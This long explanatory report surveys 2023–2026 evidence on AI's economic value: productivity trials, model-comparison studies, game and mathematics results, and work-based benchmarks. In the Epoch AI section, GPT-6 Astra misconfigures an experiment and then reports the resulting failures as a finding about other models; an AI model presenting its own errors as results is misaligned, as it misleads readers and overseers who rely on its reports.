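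The gains also varied by type of task. Access to AI raised earnings by $1.58 a minute on analysis and writing, but by only $0.34 on tasks that required several steps in other software, such as making a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. Participants could use the models only through a chat window. An agent that operates the software directly might do much better, so the $0.34 figure is a poor guide to the tools of late 2026.

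### METR's trial with experienced programmers

Programming looked like an even better job for language models, because a computer can run and test the code. In an early experiment by Sida Peng and colleagues, programmers with an AI assistant built a simple web server 56% faster. But the code for thousands of similar servers is online, and the assistant's model was probably trained on much of it.

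METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a harder test between February and June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 16 developers who had contributed to large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real bugs and features to work on and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and models from Anthropic.

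The developers completed 246 tasks. Tasks on which they could use AI took 19% longer (95% confidence interval, 2% to 39%). The unadjusted difference in average times was 34%, which is higher because the tasks randomly assigned to allow AI were slightly harder.

Beforehand, the developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they still believed AI had cut it by 20%. The economists and machine learning experts METR surveyed were even further off, forecasting cuts of 39% and 38%.

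Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write instructions, wait for the model and check its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had made major changes to the code they kept. The developers also knew things about their projects that the AI could not use because nobody had written them down. They lost more time on the tasks they knew best.

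The sixteen developers worked on mature projects with strict standards, so they are not typical of programmers, and Becker and colleagues point out that the result is compatible with large time savings on new or unfamiliar projects. Their evidence against relying on people's impressions applies more widely. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers the following May, it asked separately about their speed and the value of what they produced. The median self-reported gain was 3 times for speed but only 1.4 to 2 times for value. A person who uses AI to do many low-value tasks faster could honestly give such answers, but the 2025 developers also sincerely reported a gain even though they had been slower with AI.

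### Why the follow-up failed

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By February 2026 it had concluded that the results were unreliable. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain that more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made refusing easier.

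Even among participants, 30% to 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One said AI could finish some jobs in two hours that would otherwise take 20.

A trial can understate the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. With AI, seven take nine hours and three take one hour, which saves 34 of the 100 hours, or 34%. If the developer submits only the seven nine-hour tasks, the trial measures a saving of 10%.

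In METR's (2026) raw data, the original developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero. METR believes that both estimates probably understate the benefit, though some developers also ran several AI agents at once, which made their hours hard to count. The developers who turned down paid work to avoid giving up AI clearly value it, although they may value it for making work easier as well as faster.

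In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, Willison (2026), an experienced programmer, reports a sudden improvement during this second trial. He had not been using Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, every day because it needed correcting too often. That changed with Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, which got most everyday coding problems right. This is one person's experience, but it fits the idea that a tool becomes worth using when its errors are rare enough that checking its work takes less time than the tool saves. Such an improvement could quickly raise a tool's economic value, even if benchmark scores rise steadily.

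### Comparing one model with another

If few developers will work without AI, researchers can still compare a newer model with an older one. METR did this in a pilot study published in November 2026, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*. It randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same program run faster. METR reported that people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

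Setting the task in advance kept participants from holding back the jobs where AI would help most. But there was only one task, and it suits AI especially well because the program's running time is an automatic score and an agent can easily try many changes, as AlphaEvolve does. Most office work has no automatic score and doesn't let an agent try many changes so easily.

A much larger study, also from November 2026, found no clear advantage for Fable 5 in ordinary programming (Hua, 2026, *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*). The study used an interruption in access to the model as a natural experiment. On June 12, three days after Fable 5's release, a US export control directive forced Anthropic to withdraw it, and customers could not use it again until July 1. Most of the affected developers switched to Opus 4.8, which had scored 69.2% on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench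 Pro, compared with 80.0% for Fable 5.

Hua followed 297 Fable 5 users and compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. The measure was the share of pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that the project accepted, or merged, within seven days. In outline, the effect of having Fable 5 is

(Fable users' rate with access − their rate without it) − (the same difference for the other developers)

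Subtracting the second difference removes anything that affected everyone, such as a holiday. This left a gain of 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Hua also looked at 1,208 switches by developers to a newer Claude model at one of five other releases in 2026. Their merge rate changed by −0.9 points, with an interval from −1.9 to +0.2.

The newer models may still have been better, despite these results. More than 90% of pull requests were already being merged, so the rate had little room to rise. In a sample of about 2,000 pull requests, 95% were merged by their own author, usually without anyone else's approval. A merge therefore shows that a developer was satisfied, but it is weak evidence of the code's quality or of how long it took to write. The number of merged pull requests per week, which has no such ceiling, rose by 2.4% after developers switched models, but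 the uncertainty interval ran from a 4.9% fall to a 10.2% rise. The study therefore cannot rule out a 10% gain in finished work, which would matter a great deal to an employer.

Hua's explanation is that developers mostly hand over work that the older model can already do. When Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, more than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work. If that is typical, a model that solves harder problems saves little time until people trust it with them. The explanation would also reconcile the two studies, because METR chose a task on which a better model could do much better, while Hua observed tasks people chose themselves.

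More code can also create more work for others. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes data on 22,000 developers gathered by Faros AI, a company that monitors how software teams work. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more with AI, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than output. The data had no randomly chosen comparison group, so AI may not be responsible for all of these changes. Still, they are what one would expect if AI makes code easy to write and leaves people to check it.

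### Speeding up AI research

The largest effect reported so far was at the AI company Anthropic, where METR staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, as Lorica (2026) recounts in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speedup, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance.

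The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, which Anthropic said could help competitors.

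If the estimate is roughly right, it is evidence of faster research, an effect that Acemoglu's critics said the standard arithmetic leaves out. But the estimate measures progress by scores on well-defined tasks, not by economic output.

### Two explanations of the gap

In *The Second Half*, Yao observed that AI had beaten world champions at chess and Go and outscored most people on law exams, yet the world had not changed much "judged by economics and GDP". Yao called this the utility problem and attributed it to two differences between tests and work. First, a test usually gives the system all its instructions at the start and leaves it alone until it finishes, whereas a customer-service agent has to ask questions along the way. Second, a test treats its tasks as independent and averages the scores. An engineer who has fixed 50 bugs in a program will find the next one easier, but most tests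 give an AI system no chance to learn from earlier tasks.

Later evidence supports the first point fairly well. In Merali's experiment, better models produced better work alone but not when people used them. In a March 2026 note, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, METR found that software maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench, a popular benchmark. Agents in that benchmark cannot ask maintainers what they want or revise code after their comments, so the result shows how a score can mislead and also how much agents might gain from talking with maintainers.

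The evidence for Yao's second point is more indirect. The developers in METR's 2025 study lost the most time where they had the most experience, and the customer-support tool helped newcomers most. Both results suggest AI was a poor substitute for knowledge people build up on the job. But neither study compared a system that remembers earlier tasks with one that does not, so they cannot show how much memory alone would add.

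Yao's account also leaves out slow adoption, which delayed the gains from electric motors. Hua's developers had a stronger model available but mostly kept giving it the same kinds of work. After Fable 5 returned, its earlier users named it in 27% of their pull requests, down from 82% before the suspension.

In a 2025 article, *The real reason AI benchmarks haven't reflected economic impacts*, Anson Ho and Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI argued instead that researchers had mostly not designed benchmarks to measure economic value. A benchmark is useful for comparing models only if some succeed and others fail, so researchers chose problems just within reach of the systems they had. When models could barely write a paragraph, they would all have scored zero on a week of an accountant's work. Ho and Denain expected tests to become more realistic as models improved.

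That prediction has come true. Researchers have since built tests from paid work, including OpenAI's GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects. The Remote Labor Index measures a system's automation rate, the share of projects on which its work is judged at least as good as the human professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best system's rate rose from 2.5% at the test's release to 15.8% with Fable 5. The low starting rate supports Ho and Denain, because models that did very well on exams had failed almost every project. Epoch AI has also tried six leading models on its own staff's work. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

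More realistic benchmark tasks do not remove every problem. SWE-Bench Pro uses realistic software problems, but Fable 5's lead of nearly 11 points on it produced no clear rise in merged work. Ho and Denain explain why a chess title or an exam percentile was a poor guide to economic value. Whether a better-designed score can predict that value also depends on which tasks people give the model and how much of its work they still have to check.

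## General models at games, olympiads and open mathematical problems, 2023 to 2026

By 2023 language models were doing useful office work, which made it possible to ask whether commercially useful models were also good at games. Until late 2025 most were mediocre or worse. In 2026 the leading models quickly became strong at games that were new to them, and they also solved some of the best-known open problems in mathematics.

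### Useful models that played badly

In September 2023 the computer scientist Mathieu Acher ran hundreds of chess games between OpenAI's models and chess engines. The best model, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, played at a rating of about 1750, roughly the level of a solid club player, but it attempted an illegal move in 16% of its games. GPT-4 was better at nearly every kind of office work but played chess less reliably. In June 2025 the engineer Robert Caruso reported that ChatGPT, which then had hundreds of millions of weekly users, had lost to a chess program for the Atari 2600.

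Two months later Kaggle, Google's site for data science competitions, held a chess tournament for eight general models. OpenAI's o3 won the final 4–0 against Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, put o3's rating at about 1200 and Grok's at about 800, which is beginner level. Another entrant, Kimi K2, lost its match because it kept trying illegal moves.

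Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* is a set of 100 new positions, each with a single best move according to the engine Stockfish. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the best programming models when Anthropic released it in September 2025, found that move in about 12% of them, according to the newsletter Signal to Noise.

General models also struggled with simple video games. In early 2025 ARC Prize, a foundation that François Chollet co-founded to run his puzzle tests, had models play Snake against each other. Most lost track of where their own snake was and crashed. Around the same time Anthropic showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing Pokémon Red, and it beat three of the eight gym leaders. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue that May, but it took about 800 hours, while people usually take around 30. It also had help from map-tracking software that an independent engineer had written.

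Strength at a famous game was not sufficient for economic usefulness, since Deep Blue played superb chess but could do no office work. It was not necessary either, since the general models of 2023 to 2025 did a lot of office work despite playing poor chess. AI companies had little reason to train their models for chess because free engines already provide good moves. Epoch AI considers chess to have little broader significance, though it thinks its chess puzzles may measure planning and spatial reasoning.

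Losing at chess is weak evidence about how useful a model would be in an office, but getting lost in a long game could be a sign of a weakness that an employer would notice. A model that forgets which caves it has already searched in Pokémon may also forget what it has already tried in a long programming job.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

Epoch AI also tests models on Slay the Spire, a video game in which the player builds a deck of cards and fights up through a tower. By October 2026, the best models won over 90% of runs at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest (Ou and Chen, 2026, *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel*). Six months earlier, they had struggled to win at all (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

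Players have written a lot about Slay the Spire, so a model could have learned much of its strategy from text. Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem with software that generates new two-player betting games on demand. In their tournament, twelve models played more than 40,000 matches across 50 of these games.

ARC Prize's latest test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the controls and the goal by experiment. The Decoder reported that at the test's launch in March 2026, people with no preparation had solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for those two models, respectively. They often identified what a single action did but misinterpreted the game as a whole, or settled on a wrong idea and failed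 to drop it.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that September, scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, but the result depended on the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored at most 62.7% in the standard set-up, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The higher score came from a set-up that also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. The standard set-up is fairer for comparing models from different companies, but the other is closer to what a paying customer would use.

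Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. This partly answers Chollet's objection that game-playing programs need enormous amounts of practice. But Astra had far more prior training than any person could, and developers had had months to study the public sample games.

The 99.9% run cost about $19,000. That would be $139 a game even if the run had covered all 135 games, and not just the hidden ones that count for the score, compared with roughly $18 for a human tester who finished a game. ARC Prize does not consider Astra as generally capable as a person, and points out that the test's games are fully predictable and have fixed goals, unlike most situations outside a test.

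Astra's programming improved much less dramatically. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, gave it 62 on its index of coding agents, against 55 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1 on the index and did worse than Sol on one of its component tests. Points on different tests aren't directly comparable, but a software company that had read only the ARC-AGI-3 results would probably have expected a bigger improvement in programming.

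Shunyu Yao had complained that most tests don't let a model learn from earlier tasks the way an employee does. Epoch AI built a test that does, using Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. In the current version, a model plays the opening section ten times and can keep notes. Its score is the better of its last two attempts, out of a maximum of 21 objectives.

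Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did not improve with repetition at a game in which damage removes cards from the player's deck and a day ends when the deck runs out. The models lost 2.1 cards a round. An expert loses about 0.6, which allows about 15 rounds a day, while random play loses 3.5, which allows about five. A strategy guide written by an experienced player gained the models only 2 to 3.5 objectives, although a more explicit guide later helped them more.

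Epoch AI reported in October that Astra then got a perfect score on over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The best human tester had used the same card, so this was legitimate play. But Epoch banned the card because a high score doesn't show that a model has learned the game if a single trick can produce it. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, leading models now average above the median human and occasionally match the best one. Only 13 people completed the trial, so the human comparison is rough.

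A model could also score highly by starting well rather than by learning. Epoch checks this by comparing a model's result after ten playthroughs with its result when it gets only two. In July the difference was about zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the extra practice in one version of the experiment, and other leading models gained two or three. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 as the first to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. The evidence so far comes from one board game, but if the same ability carries over to office work, it would remove one of Yao's two differences between tests and work.

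No general model has yet beaten professional video-game players as OpenAI Five did. In November 2025 Musk proposed that xAI's Grok 5 play the best *League of Legends* team in 2026, watching the screen through a camera and reacting no faster than a person. A year later, according to the International Business Times UK, Musk was still describing what Grok 5 would be able to do once it was released.

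### From olympiad gold to the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics has taken over from board games as the source of landmark wins.

| Date | Result | System |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Experimental general models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
| May 2026 | Disproof of the unit distance conjecture | An internal OpenAI model |
| July 2026 | Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions | Anthropic's Fable |
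| September 2026 | Proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down | An internal OpenAI model |
| November 2026 | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Anthropic's Claude, working with the mathematician Levent Alpöge |

At the 2025 olympiad, both models solved five of the six problems within the students' time limits and wrote their answers in ordinary language. The year before, AlphaProof had needed a formal language and much more time to win silver. Unlike olympiad problems, the problems solved in 2026 had no previously known solutions.

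The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs among *n* points on a flat sheet can lie exactly one unit apart. A square grid with one-unit spacing gives about 2*n* pairs. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that even the best arrangements do only slightly better: for any ε above zero, the number of pairs stays below *n*¹⁺ᵋ once *n* is large enough. OpenAI's model disproved this by proving that, for some fixed ε above zero, arrangements with at least *n*¹⁺ᵋ pairs exist for arbitrarily large *n*. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

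The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which use polynomials to turn each point's coordinates into new ones. For example, one map turns (*x*, *y*) into (*x* + *y*², *y*), and another polynomial map undoes it by subtracting *y*². A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches area or volume near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, some polynomial map can undo the first. Fable's counterexample has a constant nonzero determinant but no polynomial inverse. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

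Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that the Navier–Stokes result was the second solution to a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI's model took 88 hours to find it.

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which for numbers *s* above 1 equals

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Bernhard Riemann extended the function to complex numbers and conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, it equals zero only where the real part of *s* is ½. These zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. If the hypothesis holds, a standard formula for the number of primes up to *x* is off by less than √*x* × ln *x* / 25 for all but small *x*. For *x* equal to one trillion, the error would be at most about 1.1 million in a count of 37.6 billion.

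Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis in the summer. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that the attempt produced only a related result, which raised the proportion of zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to at least 67.2%. An AI proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, followed in October. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced the full proof on November 20, a little over three months after the report of the failed attempt. He said that he guided the search from a simpler setting and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026).

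The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, the language that AlphaProof also used. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, that is probably more Lean than people have ever written. Within a day, independent mathematicians ran the proof through several proof checkers, and every step was valid. Alpöge also tried to produce a version for human readers, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", as Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

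### Mathematics compared with Go

| Feature | AlphaGo | The mathematical results |
|---|---|---|
| Paid output | Very little | Little market for proofs of famous conjectures |
| Given rules and scoring | Complete | Complete once somebody has stated the problem |
| Cheap practice | Over a million self-play games in a day | Many attempts, which software can check if they are in Lean |
| Generality | The program played only Go | Mostly general models that can also write code and documents |
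| Cost of errors and checking | A lost game | Close to nothing for a Lean proof, but days or weeks of experts' time for an ordinary one |
| Running cost and delivery | Over a thousand processors and no product | Sometimes very expensive, but the developers already have paying users |

Mathematics shares the features that make a win easier in Go, but the models that succeed at it are more general and can reach customers sooner. When AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, DeepMind had no product to sell to offices. According to OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-6 Astra*, the same model scores 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath, nearly solves ARC-AGI-3 and does professional work. A better general model can therefore reach customers immediately.

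But those customers may not benefit from its mathematical ability. Fable found the Jacobian counterexample, yet Hua's study of ordinary programming found no clear advantage for Fable 5 over an older model. Proving a famous conjecture is evidence of the hardest things a model can do, but most of the money comes from ordinary requests that earlier models could often handle.

### Cryptography, physics and proteins

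General models have also produced results in fields closer to paid work. Ten days after the Riemann proof was announced, Anthropic published four papers on lattice problems, the mathematics behind new encryption systems that should resist quantum computers. An internal Claude model found the results, and Lean checked the proofs. One paper describes a much faster quantum attack on certain lattice problems, and the others support the security of some lattice systems. In November 2026 the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of experts, concluded that the attack does not break the current US standards, but expected it to improve. Finding a weakness early is valuable because encryption protects a great deal of commerce, though the first effect may be extra work for security teams.

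*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., October 2026) tested Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. Astra got 49 right at an average cost of under $3. A typical calculation would take a world expert up to about a day, so the potential saving is large. The problems were well defined, and the researchers could compare Astra's answers with their own. They still marked several correct answers as wrong at first because the human solutions contained errors. A physicist with a new problem would have no answer to compare with and would have to take time to check Astra's.

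Protein design lacks the quick checking that helped in mathematics. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 had designed proteins that appeared to bind to five different targets, with specialised biology models helping to supply sequences and choose candidates. UA.News, summarising a *Nature* article, reported that about 11% of the designs bound. A laboratory can accept that rate by making many designs and keeping the few that work, but it has to pay for every test. Binding is also only an early step towards a medicine, as AlphaFold's record shows.

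These three results came from models with general abilities similar to those behind the famous proofs, not from applying the proofs themselves. They are therefore some evidence that the skill behind the mathematics extends beyond it. All three demonstrate capability but do not measure sales or savings.

### Solved problems and understanding

On September 11, 2026, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected that AI companies treat famous problems as a benchmark, when solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. The Riemann proof two months later was a good example of what they objected to.

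Other mathematicians had made similar arguments that June. Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, described human understanding as the goal of research in a comment in IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, 2026), Michael Harris of Columbia University writes that company publicity, repeated uncritically by the press, misrepresents what mathematicians are trying to do.

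Proving a famous conjecture was a better proxy when only people could do it, because they usually had to develop ideas that others could understand and reuse. AI proofs can also provide such ideas. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have worked through the October proof, and quotes one who called its implications "staggering". But there is no guarantee that a proof checked only by a computer will provide ideas people can reuse.

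Understanding matters less to some buyers. An engineer who needs to know whether a control system is stable may be satisfied with a checked proof that nobody can read, but a client who wants advice on designing a better system also needs the reasons.

### Is AI research the next mathematics?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel accepts that mathematicians mainly want understanding. He thinks this makes the recent results more important for AI research, because AI companies care much less than mathematicians about why a method works, as long as it trains better models. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he points out that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. He therefore expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

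His argument needs two kinds of transfer. Models' skill in mathematics has to carry over to AI research, and the methods they discover there have to improve AI at everything else. On the first, Patel says that AI research, like mathematics, has clear measures of success, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen. On the second, he gives the example of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Its inventors built it for translation, but it also worked for many kinds of text and for images. Developers likewise first tested reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and people now use them much more widely.

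The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that proofs are such a good guide. In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, he sees very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that they solved a Millennium Prize problem without either ability. That is a fair reply if AI research consists mostly of well-defined problems, but Cindy Wu, a critic whom Patel quotes, argues that most of the work is defining them. Researchers have to turn a vague aim into a measure that a model can improve without cheating.

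Patel (2026) replies in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that several good measures already exist, including how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen. Wu's objection still has force, because Epoch had to change the rules of the Earthborne Rangers test after Astra found one card that let it score highly without showing much of the skill being tested.

Testing an idea can also cost more in AI research than in mathematics. Lean can reject a bad proof with little compute, but a new training method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and finding out can take an expensive training run. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up research there. However, Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, concludes from early evidence on a new Epoch AI test that AI cannot yet fully automate AI R&D.

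Patel concedes that current AI is worse than people at almost everything, and says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot edit his videos. His forecast depends on AI research closing that gap. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI more capable than any human expert before 2029. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, in 2027, and his median date for the full automation of work is 2040.

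## Tests made from paid work, 2025 and 2026

Erdil's forecast is about the automation of work, which neither a proof nor a board game tests directly. Since 2025, several organisations have built benchmarks from tasks that people do for pay. Customers already buy this kind of output, which was true of very few landmark wins, so a high score is better evidence of economic capability than a chess title. But a score is a good guide to how a model will do on an employer's own work only if the benchmark's tasks, grading and working conditions are similar to the employer's.

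OpenAI's GDPval and the Remote Labor Index (RLI) cover many kinds of digital work. APEX-Agents, from the data company Mercor, covers banking, consulting and law. METR's time horizons cover software, and Epoch AI has tested models on the work of its own staff. Most of the table's details about GDPval, the RLI and APEX-Agents come from a comparison by Brand and Burnham (2026), *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

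| Test | Tasks | Average human time | Grading | A leading result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320, written by experts in 44 occupations | 7 hours | Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's | As good or better on 74% (February 2026) |
| RLI | 240 past freelance projects | 29 hours | Experts compare the AI's work with the freelancer's | As good or better on 15.8% (Fable 5) |
| APEX-Agents | 480, written by bankers, consultants and lawyers | 2 hours | An AI checks the answer against a list of facts | 30% (February 2026) |
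| Time horizons | 228, mostly in software | Varies widely | A program checks the result | About 12 hours (March 2026) |
| Epoch's staff work | Five kinds of work done at Epoch | Not given | The standards Epoch sets for employees | 65% of requirements met (October 2026) |

### Work for clients and employers

To build GDPval, OpenAI picked 44 computer-heavy occupations from the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a potential customer. The AI receives the customer's request and a spreadsheet of prices, and must find the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web and return a finished spreadsheet. Experts compare the result with a professional's version and choose the better one or declare a tie.

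In February 2026 the best model, GPT-5.2 Pro, won 60% of these comparisons and tied 14%. Brand and Burnham count ties as successes because some of the human work leaves little room for improvement. A customer would presumably also be happy with a tie at a much lower price. But the AI's work was worse in the other 26%, and an employer with no professional version to compare it with would have to check everything to find those cases.

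The RLI uses projects that freelancers had sold to clients on Upwork, for about $600 on average. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected the clients' instructions, the input files and the finished work. One client wanted a 3D model and realistic pictures of an existing engagement ring, with its rectangular stone replaced by a pointed oval one. Fable 5's ring looked much better than those of earlier models, but on close inspection the prongs holding the stone were crude. The Center for AI Safety did not consider the ring good enough to deliver to a client.

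The best automation rate rose from 2.5% at the RLI's release in October 2025 to 4.2% with Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3% with Opus 4.8 and 15.8% with Fable 5. Fable 5's rate corresponds to 38 of the 240 projects, so it could easily have scored 11% or 20% on another sample of similar projects. That uncertainty is too small to explain the rise from 2.5%.

Some of the rise may have come from better working conditions. In the original tests, the AI had one hour per project and few of the programs a designer would use. In the latest round, it had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent criticised its drafts. But Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both worked under the new conditions, so the difference between their results must come mostly from the models themselves or from the spending limit, which was $50 per project for Opus 4.8 and $150 for Fable 5.

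An automation rate also doesn't show whether using the AI saves money. If Fable 5 had spent the full $150 limit on every project, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, more than the average client had paid a freelancer. A buyer could lower that cost by giving the AI only the kinds of project it usually completes, but somebody would still have to inspect the results.

One task in APEX-Agents is to decide whether the data exposed in a security breach counts as personal data under European privacy law. The AI has to find the facts in a file system that also contains an unrelated client's documents and privacy laws from outside Europe. This file system is more like an office computer than the tidy sets of files in GDPval and the RLI are, although Mercor created the clutter deliberately.

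Opus 4.6 led APEX-Agents in February 2026 with a score of 30%. It might do better on ordinary tasks of the same kind, because the task writers used language models to help make these tasks harder. Brand and Burnham also suspect that the software around the models lowered their scores. It gave them 79 special tools to manage, many of which only repackaged programming tools that the models probably knew how to use directly.

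### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI's test is the closest to what an employer would do before handing work over to a machine. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports how six models did on work that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. Graders judged the models' work by the requirements that Epoch applies to its employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected their work or sent it back for revision.

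One task was to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. Astra allowed those models too little text for their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then treated these failures as an important finding about the models instead of a mistake in its own set-up. This error was worse than leaving the work unfinished, because a reader who trusted the report would have drawn a false conclusion.

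A model that meets 65% of the requirements can complete far fewer than 65% of the tasks. Suppose a task has ten essential requirements and a model has a 65% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. It will meet all ten only about 1% of the time. At 95% per requirement, it would complete about 60% of such tasks, and at 99%, about 90%. Real requirements are not independent, but the example shows how a model could improve for a long time with little benefit to an employer and then become useful quite suddenly.

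Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so Hong and colleagues removed that task from the test, and Epoch now partly automates it. The model still did poorly on more ambitious graphics. When asked to design one in Epoch's style, it crammed in too much information despite having plenty of examples to follow, while a human designer produced a clean, simple chart.

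### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR reports its results as lengths of time instead of percentages. A model's time horizon is the time a human expert needs for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The model usually works several times faster than the expert, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

A typical task is to train a classifier, a program that sorts data into categories. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain how METR decides how long each task takes. Skilled professionals make about four timed attempts at it, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks METR had no usable measurements and relied on an expert's estimate. Each AI model also attempts every task several times, and METR fits the curve

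log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

where *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes. A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is 50% where the right-hand side equals zero, so the time horizon is 2 to the power α/β.

If α is 3 and β is 0.5, the horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes. This model would succeed on about 82% of tasks that take a person 8 minutes and 27% of tasks that take a little over four hours. An employer who needed it to succeed 80% of the time could give it only tasks of up to about 9 minutes, so defining the horizon at a 50% success rate makes the number look much more impressive than an 80% rate would.

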